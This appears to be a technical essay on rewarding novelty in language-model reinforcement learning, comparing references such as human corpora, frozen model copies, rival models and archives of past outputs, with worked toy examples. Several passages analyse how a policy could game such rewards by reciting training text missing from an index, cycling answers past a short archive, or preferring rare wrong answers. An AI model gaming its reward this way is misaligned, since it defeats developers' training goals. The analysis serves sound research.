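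### Whether readers value distance from a corpus

Rewarding a model for moving away from human writing is only useful if readers like the results. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 26 professional writers. They read passages of *New Yorker* fiction and passages that language models had written from summaries of the same stories. They gave 8,618 ratings of short expressions, judging whether each made sense alone, fitted its context and seemed novel. Expressions that met all three conditions counted as creative. For the main analysis, the researchers used OLMo and OLMo-2, open models with public training data, so that they could measure how rare each expression's word sequences were in that data.

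Rarity helped to predict creativity. An increase of one standard deviation in rarity roughly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative, which would raise a 5 percent chance to about 9 percent. Yet about 91 percent of the ratings for expressions in the rarest quarter were not creative. The writers marked as novel only 7 percent of all the expressions they rated, so the rarest quarter was only slightly better than average. About a quarter of the creative expressions were less rare than the average expression, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses ordinary words to describe an absent partner.

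In the human passages, rarer expressions fitted their context as well as common ones. In the models' passages they fitted worse, and the effect was stronger for OLMo-2, the larger and newer of the two models. This is the more worrying result for training, because a reward for corpus distance would push a model toward the expressions it handles least well. In a smaller follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, rarer expressions also tended to fit worse, but the trend was not statistically significant. One of GPT-5's rarest expressions, about blessings in a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs", failed the context test.

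These results describe text from models that nobody had trained for novelty. Training could teach a model to use rare expressions better, provided that the rest of the reward penalised the ones that didn't fit. A language model may not be good enough to judge which ones don't fit. Saakyan and colleagues asked several models to find the expressions that the writers had marked. They scored the models with F1, which combines how many of the marked expressions a model finds with how many of its choices are right, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 scored about 41 for novel expressions, against about 10 for random choices, but only about 14 for expressions that didn't fit their context, against 2 for random choices.

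Judges did better as a replacement for the index. Saakyan and colleagues used three expert writers' preferences between pairs of passages, in which a trained writer and a language model had each imitated a famous author. The experts were more likely to prefer passages with a higher Creativity Index, with an odds ratio of 1.66. The number of novel expressions that GPT-5 found per word had an odds ratio of 1.88, and adding the Creativity Index to it didn't improve the prediction. The difference is small and comes from only three experts and one kind of writing, but the result gives little reason to build a web-scale index just to reward good prose.

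A separate quality score looks more promising as a counterweight. Reward models trained on professional editors' corrections of machine-written text gave higher scores to passages with more creative expressions and to passages with more fitting ones. Their scores cover a whole passage, so they don't show which phrase went wrong, but a reward needs only one number per response.

### Copies and gaps in the index

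Novelty against a corpus also depends on what the corpus contains. Text already in the index scores zero, however original it was when it was written. Lu and colleagues faced this problem with famous writers, whose books appear widely on the web, so before scoring a human text they removed every document that copied, quoted or cited it.

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, searched the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens, for text from its validation set. The validation set is supposed to contain text that models haven't encountered, but about 2.4 percent of its documents, cut to 1,000 tokens, appeared whole in the training data, and 25 percent shared a run of 50 tokens with it. To avoid this overlap, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile's collection date as their baseline.

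The choice of baseline reversed the conclusion. One of the paper's measures is the length, at each position in a text, of the longest run of tokens ending there that also occurs in the corpus. It averaged 29.9 tokens for the validation documents, 6.2 for text by Pythia-12B, a model trained on the Pile, and 4.7 for the newer human text. The model therefore looks far more original than people when compared with the validation set, but less original when compared with the newer text, at least for runs of more than four tokens. For example, 93 percent of the model's ten-token runs were new, compared with 98 percent in the newer human text. A developer who wants a policy to be as novel as human writing would set the novelty threshold much too low if they based it on contaminated text.

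Documents missing from the index cause the opposite error. RedPajama's text ends two years before GPT-4's training data does, and OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on private data. If GPT-4 repeated a passage from either source, the index would count it as original. To score GPT-4, Lu and colleagues therefore replaced RedPajama with text from three open models with cutoff dates similar to GPT-4's, which they had continue 150,000 RedPajama sentences. Against this corpus, professional novelists scored 30 percent higher than GPT-4. The method relies on the assumption that models with similar training data repeat similar patterns, and it measures distance from other models' text, not from human writing.

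Gaps in the index would do more harm in training than in evaluation, where they only make the novelty score too high. During training, the policy would get a higher reward whenever it copied from a document missing from the index, so it could learn to recite that part of its training data. The safest index contains everything the model learned from, which usually only the model's developer can provide.

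Some matches are also harmless or even necessary. Merrill and colleagues found that many of the passages Pythia-12B copied were software licences and standard opening lines of code. One 64-token stretch of the Apache licence appears about 45,000 times in the Pile. A programmer who asks for a licence wants that exact wording, and a novelty reward would discourage it. A developer could exclude such prompts from the novelty reward, or set the index to ignore passages that occur in thousands of documents, since these are mostly standard wording.

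Sampling settings also change the score. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are, 93 percent of Pythia-12B's ten-token runs were new. At 0.5, which favours the most likely tokens, 71 percent were. A policy that looks novel enough in training at a temperature of 1 can therefore produce more familiar phrases if it is deployed at a lower one.

The index that Merrill and colleagues built takes about 29 bytes per token, or close to 10 terabytes for the Pile, which they split into 30 parts. Search time grows with the length of the response, not the size of the corpus, so a bigger corpus requires more storage but not more training time.

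## Measuring novelty against other models or a frozen earlier copy

The reference set can also come from another language model. The simplest choice is a copy of the policy, frozen before reinforcement learning begins. The developer has this copy's parameters, so the training program can compute the probability the copy gives any response without collecting samples. With other developers' models, the program can usually compare responses only with those models' answers.

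### Rewarding what the frozen copy was unlikely to write

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, tried this on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They fine-tuned it on worked solutions to logic puzzles and froze a copy of the result. Then they continued with reinforcement learning on puzzles and tested the policy on competition mathematics, which neither stage included. They used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that trained more reliably on responses of about 25,000 tokens. For each prompt the policy writes eight responses, and the bonus works as follows:

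1. A checker marks the correct responses. Wrong ones get no bonus.
2. For each token of a correct response, the program takes minus the logarithm of the probability that the frozen copy gives it. The novelty score is the average of the 100 largest values.
3. The program subtracts the mean score of the correct responses, divides by their standard deviation and limits the result to between −2 and 2.
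4. It multiplies the result by 0.1 and adds it to the response's ordinary reward.

Suppose four of the eight responses are correct and have scores of 5, 5, 5 and 7. The mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 1, so the standardised scores are −0.5 for the three familiar solutions and +1.5 for the unusual one. If a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the rewards become 0.95 and 1.15. GRPO then subtracts the group mean of 0.5, which gives advantages of +0.45 and +0.65. Training still makes the familiar solutions more likely, but it increases the probability of the unusual one more.

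The 100-token rule exists because almost every token in a long response is predictable. Scores for different solutions to one puzzle had a standard deviation of only 0.024 when averaged over the whole response, compared with 0.276 when averaged over the top 100 tokens. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that a bonus based on the full average would be too small to matter, but their formula divides by the standard deviation, so the bonus is the same size however small the spread is. A better reason for the rule is that such small differences may be mostly noise, which the division would magnify.

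Standardising makes the reward depend on the groupmates again, even with a fixed reference. A response gets a larger bonus when its correct groupmates are more predictable, and the bonuses in a group add up to zero unless a score hits the limit. This works with GRPO, but Team-GRPO credits each response with its effect on the group's total, so it would cancel the bonus. Developers using Team-GRPO should add the raw score instead.

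### What the bonus changed

The main test was OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult competition problems. To see how the reasoning changed, the experimenters trained a classifier to sort passages of each response into nine types, such as computing, checking, hypothesising and backtracking (abandoning an approach).

| Stage | pass@1 | pass@32 | Hypothesising, times per response | Backtracking, times per response |
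|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| After fine-tuning on puzzles | 2.7% | 23% | 2.02 | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning, no bonus | 2.8% | 29% | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning with bonus | 3.2% | 36% | 1.20 | 0.41 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced longer chains of computing and checking and removed most of the hypothesising and backtracking. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that once the policy usually picks a workable approach to a puzzle, trying alternatives seldom changes the result, so training makes the model try them less often. But on hard mathematics the first approach often fails. One problem asks for the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. In one attempt, the model trained without the bonus found a lower bound of 480, wrote that it might not be achievable, and answered 480 anyway. The model trained with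 the bonus first guessed that the three numbers were equal, found that this guess failed a test for a minimum, dropped it and reached the correct value of about 482.

The seven-point gain is only seven problems. The model with the bonus solved 16 problems that the other missed, and missed 9 that the other solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 23 percent of the time. The comparison uses one full-scale run of each kind, each scored at its best training step. On two easier sets of problems, pass@32 with the bonus was 1.3 points higher on one and 2 points lower on the other.

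The link to backtracking is also weaker than the table suggests. On the 16 problems that only the bonus model solved, hypothesising and backtracking occurred close together in 3 of its 24 successful attempts. They never occurred together in the other model's 512 attempts, so the bonus preserved the combination. But most of the extra successes came without it.

The bonus lowered accuracy on some of the training tasks. Accuracy on Bridges, one of the four puzzle types, was 79.5 percent without the bonus and 46 percent with it at the step that did best on mathematics. Accuracy also fell from 57 to 47 percent on another type and rose on the remaining two.

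*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) tested a different novelty bonus, random network distillation, which did clearer harm. This method trains a small network on earlier outputs to predict a fixed random network's response, and treats a new output as novel when the prediction is poor. Adding the bonus to DAPO's reward lowered accuracy on mathematics, averaged over three random seeds. The loss disappeared when the bonus went to a separate explorer policy and a second model learned from the explorer, and this setup beat plain DAPO at several bonus weights. A developer can therefore seek novelty in one model without adding the bonus to the reward of the model that users get.

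### Whether the reference has to be frozen

Maniparambil and colleagues argue that if the novelty score came from the current policy, the target would drift toward whatever the policy already does well, weakening the push toward variety. They didn't test this by training against a moving reference, and their small-scale trials compared the novelty bonus only with methods that raise the policy's entropy. A plain entropy bonus tied with the novelty bonus at a pass@32 of 28 percent, but the entropy run got worse after step 5, while the novelty run stayed stable through step 20.

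Other methods score novelty under the current policy. *XRPO* (2025) increases the advantage of a correct response that is atypical for the policy, and *CDE* (2025) adds a bonus, capped relative to the ordinary reward, for responses that are surprising under the policy.

The four fruits show what freezing changes. Let the novelty score be minus the logarithm of an answer's probability, with weight λ, and let a KL penalty of strength β hold the policy near its starting point π₀. In the puzzle experiment the frozen copy was also the KL reference, so π₀ plays both parts. By the balance argument from the previous section, training settles at

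frozen copy as reference: π(y) proportional to π₀(y)^(1 − λ/β)

current policy as reference: π(y) proportional to π₀(y)^(1 / (1 + λ/β))

| λ/β | Frozen copy: probability of quince | Frozen copy: chance that two answers differ | Current policy: probability of quince | Current policy: chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
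| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.73 |

With a frozen copy, the four fruits become equally likely at a ratio of 1. Above 1, the exponent is negative and the order reverses, so the answer that was rarest before training becomes the most common. With the current policy as the reference, the exponent stays positive and the fruits only move closer to equal. The weakening of the signal, which Maniparambil and colleagues want to avoid, stops the policy from overshooting.

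Their counts also suggest that a moving reference might have protected backtracking better. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut backtracking to a fifth of the frozen copy's rate. A policy that has nearly stopped backtracking gives it a lower probability than the frozen copy does, so measuring novelty against that policy would reward backtracking more. Their bonus is standardised and capped, so it doesn't follow the formula exactly, and it could add at most 0.2 to a reward of about 1. The best mathematics results came at step 15, probably too early for any reversal to appear. Freezing the reference looks safe for a small bonus in a short run, but riskier when the bonus is large and the run is long.

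The frozen copy may also have little variety, since supervised fine-tuning often narrows a model before reinforcement learning begins. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found this pattern in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models, where the average similarity between answers after supervised fine-tuning was above 0.7 for most of 100 open-ended prompts. They then fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model still compared it to a river in 48 of 100 samples and didn't learn the sandwich comparison. The model needed five to seven copies of an implausible example to learn it.

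If the frozen copy mostly writes about rivers, a novelty reward measured against it strongly favors other subjects. But the policy starts out as the same model, so it rarely samples text far from what it usually writes, and the reward can reinforce only the alternatives it samples.

### How similar different developers' models are

A developer might instead want a model whose answers differ from those of competing assistants. The best-known evidence that such answers are alike comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 25 models. The average embedding similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching". For each prompt, the 50 most similar answers came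 from about eight models on average.

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this evidence and found it weaker than it appeared. The lower end of the similarity range between models is about the same as the similarity they measured between answers that express different ideas. The count of eight models would be 1 if every model's answers were entirely distinct and about 22 if the choice of model made no difference, so eight is closer to the value for distinct models. Some concentration remained after their checks, with 80.5 percent of the metaphors about time in their own sample comparing time to a river. But people have used that metaphor since antiquity, and the original study had no human answers to show whether models overuse it.

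Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) supplied a human baseline in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages that had each been answered by about three people, and collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open-weight models.

| Pair of answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.657 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
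| Same model, sampled twice | 0.857 |

Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the 13 languages, all but Basque. This gap in similarity is smaller than the one between a model's repeated answers and different people's answers. It is also less well tested, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, and the checks for length and choice of embedding covered only the comparison within a model. Still, different models do appear to give moderately similar answers. People who want variety get more of it by switching models than by asking the same one again.

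Changing the prompt or the sampling method can reduce similarity among answers with less compute than training. Schaeffer and colleagues put the reference into the prompt by telling models to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. Among the answers that a labelling model could classify, the share giving the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. *Beyond the Hivemind* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) had each model invent a persona before answering and sampled at a very high temperature from the tokens that passed a filter. This lowered the average similarity among one model's answers from about 0.85 to 0.65, and a judge model still rated the answers around 7 out of 10 for coherence.

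### Building a reward from other models' answers

No published training run appears to reward a language model for differing from other developers' models. *Forty Shades of Blue* comes closest, but it compares the policy with itself in other roles. The analysis below is therefore based on the formulas rather than on experiments.

The developer would first collect answers from the other models to every training prompt, which comes to 5 million answers for 10,000 prompts, ten models and 50 answers per prompt from each model. If five of the ten models come from one company, its habits count for half of the reference set, so it may be better to weight each model by how many people use it. Storing the answers is safer than querying the models during training, because providers withdraw models. Two of the 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues used became unavailable before the team had finished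 its checks.

Fifty stored answers are enough to find a model's most common answers but can miss less common ones. If a model names mango 5 percent of the time, there is an 8 percent chance that none of its 50 stored answers is mango. The stored sample stays the same throughout training, so an answer missing from it by chance keeps an inflated novelty score. Groupmates are sampled again at every step, so their errors average out.

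Suppose the other models together answer "apple" 85 percent of the time, "banana" 10 percent, "mango" 5 percent and "quince" never. An answer's novelty score is one minus its share of these answers. The last column gives the expected update to each answer's softmax score, as in the earlier sections.

| Answer | Policy | Other models | Novelty score | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 | −0.162 |
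| banana | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | +0.104 |
| mango | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.046 |
| quince | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 | +0.012 |

As with human writing, the policy becomes more varied at first, but the policy with the highest average score always answers "quince". The reward can therefore make the model different from its competitors while it still gives users the same fruit every time they ask. It also gives almost the same score to a fruit that people often name but models rarely do as to one that hardly anybody names.

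Adding a groupmate novelty score restores the variety. With equal weights, equal quality and no group baseline, training would settle at probabilities of about 0.28 for banana, 0.33 for mango, 0.38 for quince and 0 for apple. Two answers would differ 66 percent of the time. A developer who thinks some users should still hear "apple" would have to give the other models' answers much less weight.

On questions with one right answer, the answers that other models rarely give are mostly wrong. The number 196 has nine divisors. If the other models answer "9" in 95 percent of samples and never answer "8", then "9" has a novelty score of 0.05 and "8" has a score of 1. As with "carburettor" in the previous section, the wrong answer gets the higher reward once the novelty weight is large enough. If only correct answers can earn the bonus, they are all "9", so the bonus has no effect unless the score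 also compares methods.

Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so the developer must rely on a reward model or a judge model to reject answers that are unusual but bad. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that these models' scores matched human ratings less closely when answers were similar in quality or divided the raters. Part of the drop among similar answers is statistical, since a narrower range of quality lowers the correlation. The drop where raters disagreed is more worrying, because unusual answers are likely to divide people.

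### Two models trained against each other

A reference built from competitors' models stays fixed only while the competitors don't respond. Suppose two developers each reward their model for differing from the other's, and the models can answer only "apple" or "banana". Model A says "apple" 70 percent of the time and model B 60 percent, so their answers differ 46 percent of the time.

If both models train together in small steps and each model's reward uses the other's current probabilities, both move toward "banana" at first. B's probability of saying "apple" drops below half before A's does. From then on, "apple" is the better answer for A and "banana" is the better answer for B. By the end of training, A always says "apple" and B always says "banana", so neither model varies its own answer to the prompt.

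In practice, each developer would probably collect the other's answers once, at release, and train against them for months. Both sets of answers are mostly apple, so both developers train their models to always say banana, and the released models agree every time. After the next collection, both models switch to apple, provided that each still samples it occasionally, and they agree again. Collecting answers more often during training would prevent this. So would taking turns, because the second developer would then train against a model that had already switched.

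The same thing can happen when the developers pay no attention to each other. If ten of them use the stored answers from the fruit table, the reward pushes all ten models toward "quince". Each model would score 1.0 against the stored answers, but a user who asked all ten would get the same answer from each.

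## Measuring novelty against an archive of past outputs

If the training program adds the policy's own answers to a stored set after each step, the set stops being a fixed reference and becomes an archive, and an answer loses novelty every time the policy gives it. The policy then can't keep earning the top score by settling on "quince", as it could against human writing or a frozen model, or by repeating the same four fruits at every step, as it could against its groupmates. But an archive rewards covering many answers over the whole run, and a policy can do that while repeating a single answer within each step.

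### Counts and nearest neighbours

One common score is the count bonus, which depends on how often an answer already occurs in the archive:

bonus = β / √N

Here N is the number of earlier occurrences and β is a weight. The bonus halves each time N quadruples. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023), a paper on agents that explore simulated environments, also describes a stricter version that gives a bonus of 1 the first time something occurs and nothing after that.

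The other common score is the distance from a response to the closest stored output (the nearest form from the first section). When outputs are treated only as same or different, this score equals the stricter count. Embedding distances give partial credit to a response that resembles a stored output without matching it.

Suppose the archive holds 100 past answers to "Name a fruit", in the proportions of the running example, and β is 1.

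| Answer | Count | Count bonus | Distance to the nearest stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 70 | 0.12 | 0 |
| banana | 20 | 0.22 | 0 |
| mango | 8 | 0.35 | 0 |
| quince | 2 | 0.71 | 0 |

A fifth fruit, such as papaya, has a count of 0, so the formula would divide by zero. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses 1/√(N + 1) in its example, which would give papaya a bonus of 1. The nearest-neighbour score also gives papaya 1, but it gives the four known fruits 0, however rare they have been, so a policy that never samples a fifth fruit gets no signal from this score.

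### Covering the answers one at a time

Suppose the policy gives eight answers per step and always chooses the fruit with the highest count bonus. The program scores the eight answers and then adds them to the archive. The table shows each fruit's bonus at the start of the step.

| Step | apple | banana | mango | quince | Answer given eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.71 | quince |
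| 2 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.32 | mango |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.32 | quince |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 | mango |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.24 | quince |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | banana |

The eight quinces in the first step raise quince's count from 2 to 10. Its bonus drops to 0.32, below mango's 0.35, so the policy switches to mango. It returns to apple in step 25, when the counts of the other three fruits have all passed apple's 70. From then on the policy alternates among the four fruits, and their shares of the archive even out.

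Even coverage also earns the largest total bonus. The bonuses for the first N occurrences of an answer add up to about 2√N. Over 280 answers, a policy that gives each of the four fruits 70 times collects about 67, while one that gives a single fruit 280 times collects about 33.

Within each step, however, all eight answers are the same, so someone using the model from step 6 would get "banana" every time. The bonus favours this because all eight answers are compared with the same archive, and repeating an answer within a step doesn't lower its score. In step 1, a group of eight quinces earns an average of 0.71, while a group with two of each fruit earns 0.35.

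Real training shifts probabilities gradually, so most groups will mix several fruits. But gradual training also makes a large archive slow to respond. If the counts were 7,000, 2,000, 800 and 200, quince would need 600 more occurrences to catch up with mango, which would take 75 steps at eight quinces per step. During that time the archive acts much like a fixed reference, and the policy can converge on quince. If every group ends up containing only quinces, GRPO's advantages are all zero, and the shrinking bonus has no effect until the policy happens to sample another fruit.

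It helps to add the group to the archive before scoring it. Eight quinces then earn 0.32 each, while a single quince would earn 0.58, and the best possible group has five quinces and three mangoes. This change also brings back some of the distortion from GRPO's group mean.

Differences in quality matter more with an archive than with groupmates, because the bonus fades as the counts grow. Suppose banana has a quality of 1 and is so common that its bonus is negligible, while mango has a quality of 0.5. With a bonus of β/√N, where N is the answer's count and β is 1, mango scores higher only while 0.5 + 1/√N exceeds 1, or until its count reaches 4. With a quality gap of 0.1, the limit would be about 100. In general, the bonus outweighs the gap for about (β / gap)² tries of the worse answer. This suits a search for good answers that the policy hasn't found yet, but it doesn't produce lasting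 variety among answers of unequal quality.

### A small archive for each prompt

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, combined an archive with groupmates to train small models on mathematics problems. For each prompt, a memory holds embeddings of the six most recent correct responses. One training step runs as follows:

1. The policy writes six responses to a prompt, a checker marks the correct ones, and an embedding model processes all six.
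2. The program compares each correct response with the stored responses and with its correct groupmates. The novelty score is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity it finds.
3. Wrong responses get a novelty score of 0, so the policy gains nothing from unusual mistakes.
4. GRPO computes its advantages from correctness alone and divides them by the group's standard deviation.
5. The program adds γ times the novelty score to each advantage, with γ set to 1.
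6. The new correct responses enter the memory and push out the oldest ones.

Since the other outputs in the group count as references, six copies of one solution all score 0. The eight quinces would no longer earn full marks under this rule.

The order of steps 4 and 5 matters because normalizing the novelty scores together with the rewards can magnify small differences in novelty. Suppose all six responses are correct, five have a novelty score of 0.05 and one has 0.20. GRPO's own advantages are zero, so the final advantages are +0.05 for the five familiar solutions and +0.20 for the unusual one. If the program had added the novelty scores to the rewards before step 4, GRPO would have subtracted the mean of 1.075 and divided by a standard deviation of about 0.056. The familiar solutions would then have advantages of −0.45 and the unusual one +2.24. A correct response in a group with three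 correct and three wrong responses gets only +1, so a small difference between embeddings would outweigh the difference between right and wrong answers.

Adding the bonus afterwards also avoids the loss from subtracting the group mean, since GRPO never subtracts the mean of the novelty scores. But every correct response then gets a bonus of zero or more, so part of the bonus only strengthens the reward for being correct.

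Hu and colleagues prove that the novelty score can measure coverage under two assumptions. The first is that correct solutions fall into separate approaches, with a similarity of 1 within an approach and 0 between approaches. The second is that the memory holds one example of each approach found so far. The score then equals the number of new approaches a response adds. A memory of six recent responses doesn't satisfy the second assumption. If all six responses in the latest group are correct, they replace everything in the memory, and an approach the policy used one visit earlier counts as new again.

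*ExTra* also has a part for hard prompts. When all six responses to a prompt are wrong, it picks a partial solution that the policy wrote with little uncertainty and lets the policy continue from there in a later batch. The table shows each part's effect on Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| GRPO with restarts only | 48.0% | 65.2% |
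| GRPO with novelty bonus only | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| Full *ExTra* | 52.0% | 73.2% |

The novelty bonus alone added 4.0 points on a single attempt (pass@1) and 4.2 points on the best of 16 (pass@16). Restarts alone lowered pass@16 but helped when combined with the novelty bonus. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the full method added 1.0 point to pass@1 and 2.6 to pass@16.

Nine problems account for 5 of the 6.8 points that the full method gained in average pass@16. Two of the six sets come from the AIME competition and have 30 problems each, yet they count as much in the average as a set with 500. Pass@16 rose by 20 points on one of them and by 10 on the other, which is six more problems solved on the first and three more on the second.

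The bonus weight also had a narrow useful range. With the restarts, pass@16 was 65.2 percent without a bonus, 68.2 at a weight γ of 0.5, 73.2 at 1 and 60.9 at 5. Replacing the embeddings with a score for new four-word sequences gave 68.2 percent, and a score for responses to which the policy assigned low probability gave 67.9. No run removed the memory and kept only the groupmates, so the archive's own contribution is unclear from these results.

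### One archive or many

A per-prompt archive is useful only if prompts come up more than once. *ExTra* drew 512 prompts in each of 250 steps. If its training set has about 17,000 problems, the size of a similar set that other papers use, each prompt came up seven or eight times, about 33 steps apart. With Darling's 10,000 prompts and 32 prompts per step, the first repeat would come after 312 steps. In a run that reaches each prompt once, the archive for that prompt is still empty when it is needed, leaving only the groupmates as references. A developer can calculate in advance how many times each prompt will come up on average by multiplying the steps by the prompts per step and dividing by the number of different prompts.

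A single archive for all prompts starts filling at the first step and can discourage habits that carry over across prompts. In case X, the same four heroes' names recur for every prompt, so a shared archive of names would hold each one three times after the twelve stories. Each name would then earn 1/√3, or 0.58, on any later prompt, and a new name would earn more.

Comparing whole texts brings back the topic problem from the pooled batch. Measuring distance to the nearest stored text reduces the problem, because that text will usually be an answer to the same prompt if the archive has one. If it has none, almost any response looks novel, and the bonus does little to distinguish better responses from worse ones.

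### What to store

The choice of what to count can matter more than the formula. Viteri and colleagues show this with an imaginary machine whose alarm will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, an agent chooses between an inspection mode, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off the display, and a play mode, which keeps the display showing digits and colours generated by a known random rule. A count bonus on the observations favours play mode because the display keeps changing, while inspection soon leaves the agent with a blank screen. They prove that over 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection, so the agent never learns whether the alarm will ring, which was the only thing it didn't already know.

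An archive of exact wordings has the same flaw, since the policy can rephrase one joke indefinitely. It is better to store the feature that should vary, such as the hero's name, the solution method or the type of joke. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea with agents in simulated games. They added short descriptions of what was happening, such as "open the red door", to two exploration methods, one that measured novelty and one that set goals for the agent. The extended versions outperformed the originals by 47 to 85 percent across 13 tasks. However, the novelty method did worse when it used the descriptions without its measure of raw game states, so a coarse feature may work best alongside a finer one.

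Long reasoning texts almost never repeat exactly, so counting exact matches would give almost every one a count of zero. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates counts with a network instead of a stored list. Each time a text occurs, the program draws 20 random values, each +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict them from a representation of that text. Because the values are random, the best prediction for each of the 20 is the average of its draws for that text. The squares of these averages equal 1 after one occurrence and have a mean of about 1/N after N occurrences, so the square root of the network's mean squared output estimates 1/√N. Similar texts have similar representations and therefore share a count, and the network serves as an archive for all prompts without storing any text.

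The network gave high bonuses to new lines of reasoning, but also to unneeded Python code in answers to mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore discard the bonus on code, meaningless repetition and odd characters. GRPO with the bonus had an average single-attempt accuracy of 38.9 percent without this filter and 42.2 percent with it, compared with 40.5 percent for ordinary GRPO. Adding the method to DAPO raised accuracy from 42.2 to 44.9 percent, and the share of problems solved in at least one of 8 to 256 attempts from 66.9 to 69.0 percent.

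This method caps each response's new advantage at 1.5 times the ordinary one. In a group where every response is correct, the ordinary advantages are zero, so the cap removes the bonus. With *ExTra*, however, the bonus is the only signal in such a group.

The archive also needs a rule for which outputs to store. *ExTra* stores only correct responses. If it also stored wrong ones, a correct solution that shared most of its text with an earlier failed attempt would receive little reward for novelty.

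### How long to keep it

An archive that drops old outputs uses less memory, but the policy can then score well by repeating the outputs that were dropped. Suppose the archive holds the last 16 answers and the policy gives eight per step. If the policy answers "quince" eight times, then "mango" eight times, then "banana" eight times, and repeats this cycle, each fruit has left the archive by the time the policy names it again. The policy can earn the full score indefinitely with these three answers. For this reason, an attacker model in red-teaming needs a long archive.

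For a general assistant, it is reasonable to drop some old outputs from the archive. A permanent archive would keep penalising a good answer even if the policy had stopped giving it thousands of steps ago.

Storage rarely limits the size of the archive. A run of 1,000 steps with 100 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt produces 800,000 responses. If each embedding has 1,024 numbers of four bytes, the embeddings take up about 3.3 gigabytes, which fits on a single graphics processor. Comparing the 800 responses of one step with the whole archive takes roughly 0.66 trillion multiplications, which the processor can do in about a second. Computing the embeddings can take longer. In *ExTra*, the novelty score added about 200 seconds to each training step, although the memory held only six responses per prompt. The score for four-word sequences added about 37 seconds.

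### Molecules and the average of past policies

Drug researchers have used archives of this kind for years. They train chemical language models, which write a molecule as a string of characters, to produce molecules that a scoring program rates highly. Gummesson Svensson, Engkvist and colleagues (2026) report in *Diverse Mini-Batch Selection in Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Chemical Exploration* that without some exploration technique, such a model easily ends up producing only a few kinds of high-scoring molecule.

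The usual remedy is a diversity filter, which groups molecules by their scaffold, the core structure that related molecules share. In the version that *Utilizing Reinforcement Learning for de novo Drug Design* (2023) describes, the program stores each new molecule that earns a reward of at least 0.4. Once 25 stored molecules have the same scaffold, any further molecule with that scaffold gets a reward of 0.

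If every response in a group shared the scaffold when it reached 25 stored molecules, the sudden cutoff would reduce all their rewards to 0 and leave GRPO with nothing to reinforce. *Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning for de novo Drug Design* (2024) compares the cutoff with penalties that grow gradually with the number of stored molecules, including a linear one. If the reward fell evenly from its full value at no stored molecules to 0 at 25, a molecule whose scaffold already had ten would keep 60 percent of its reward, and the policy could begin to shift away from that scaffold before the reward reached 0.

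The same filter would harm a chatbot. After the policy had answered "apple" 25 times, another "apple" would get as little reward as "carburettor", and training would drive the policy away from the most common sensible answer. In drug design this does no damage, because the researchers want the molecules that the run has found. The algorithm that Gummesson Svensson and colleagues present returns the evaluated molecules along with the trained policy, whereas chatbot users get only the policy.

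One method leaves the reward unchanged. The policy generates many molecules, and the method selects a small, varied subset, then scores only those molecules and uses only them in the update. This requires fewer expensive evaluations, and a molecule's score stays the same throughout training.

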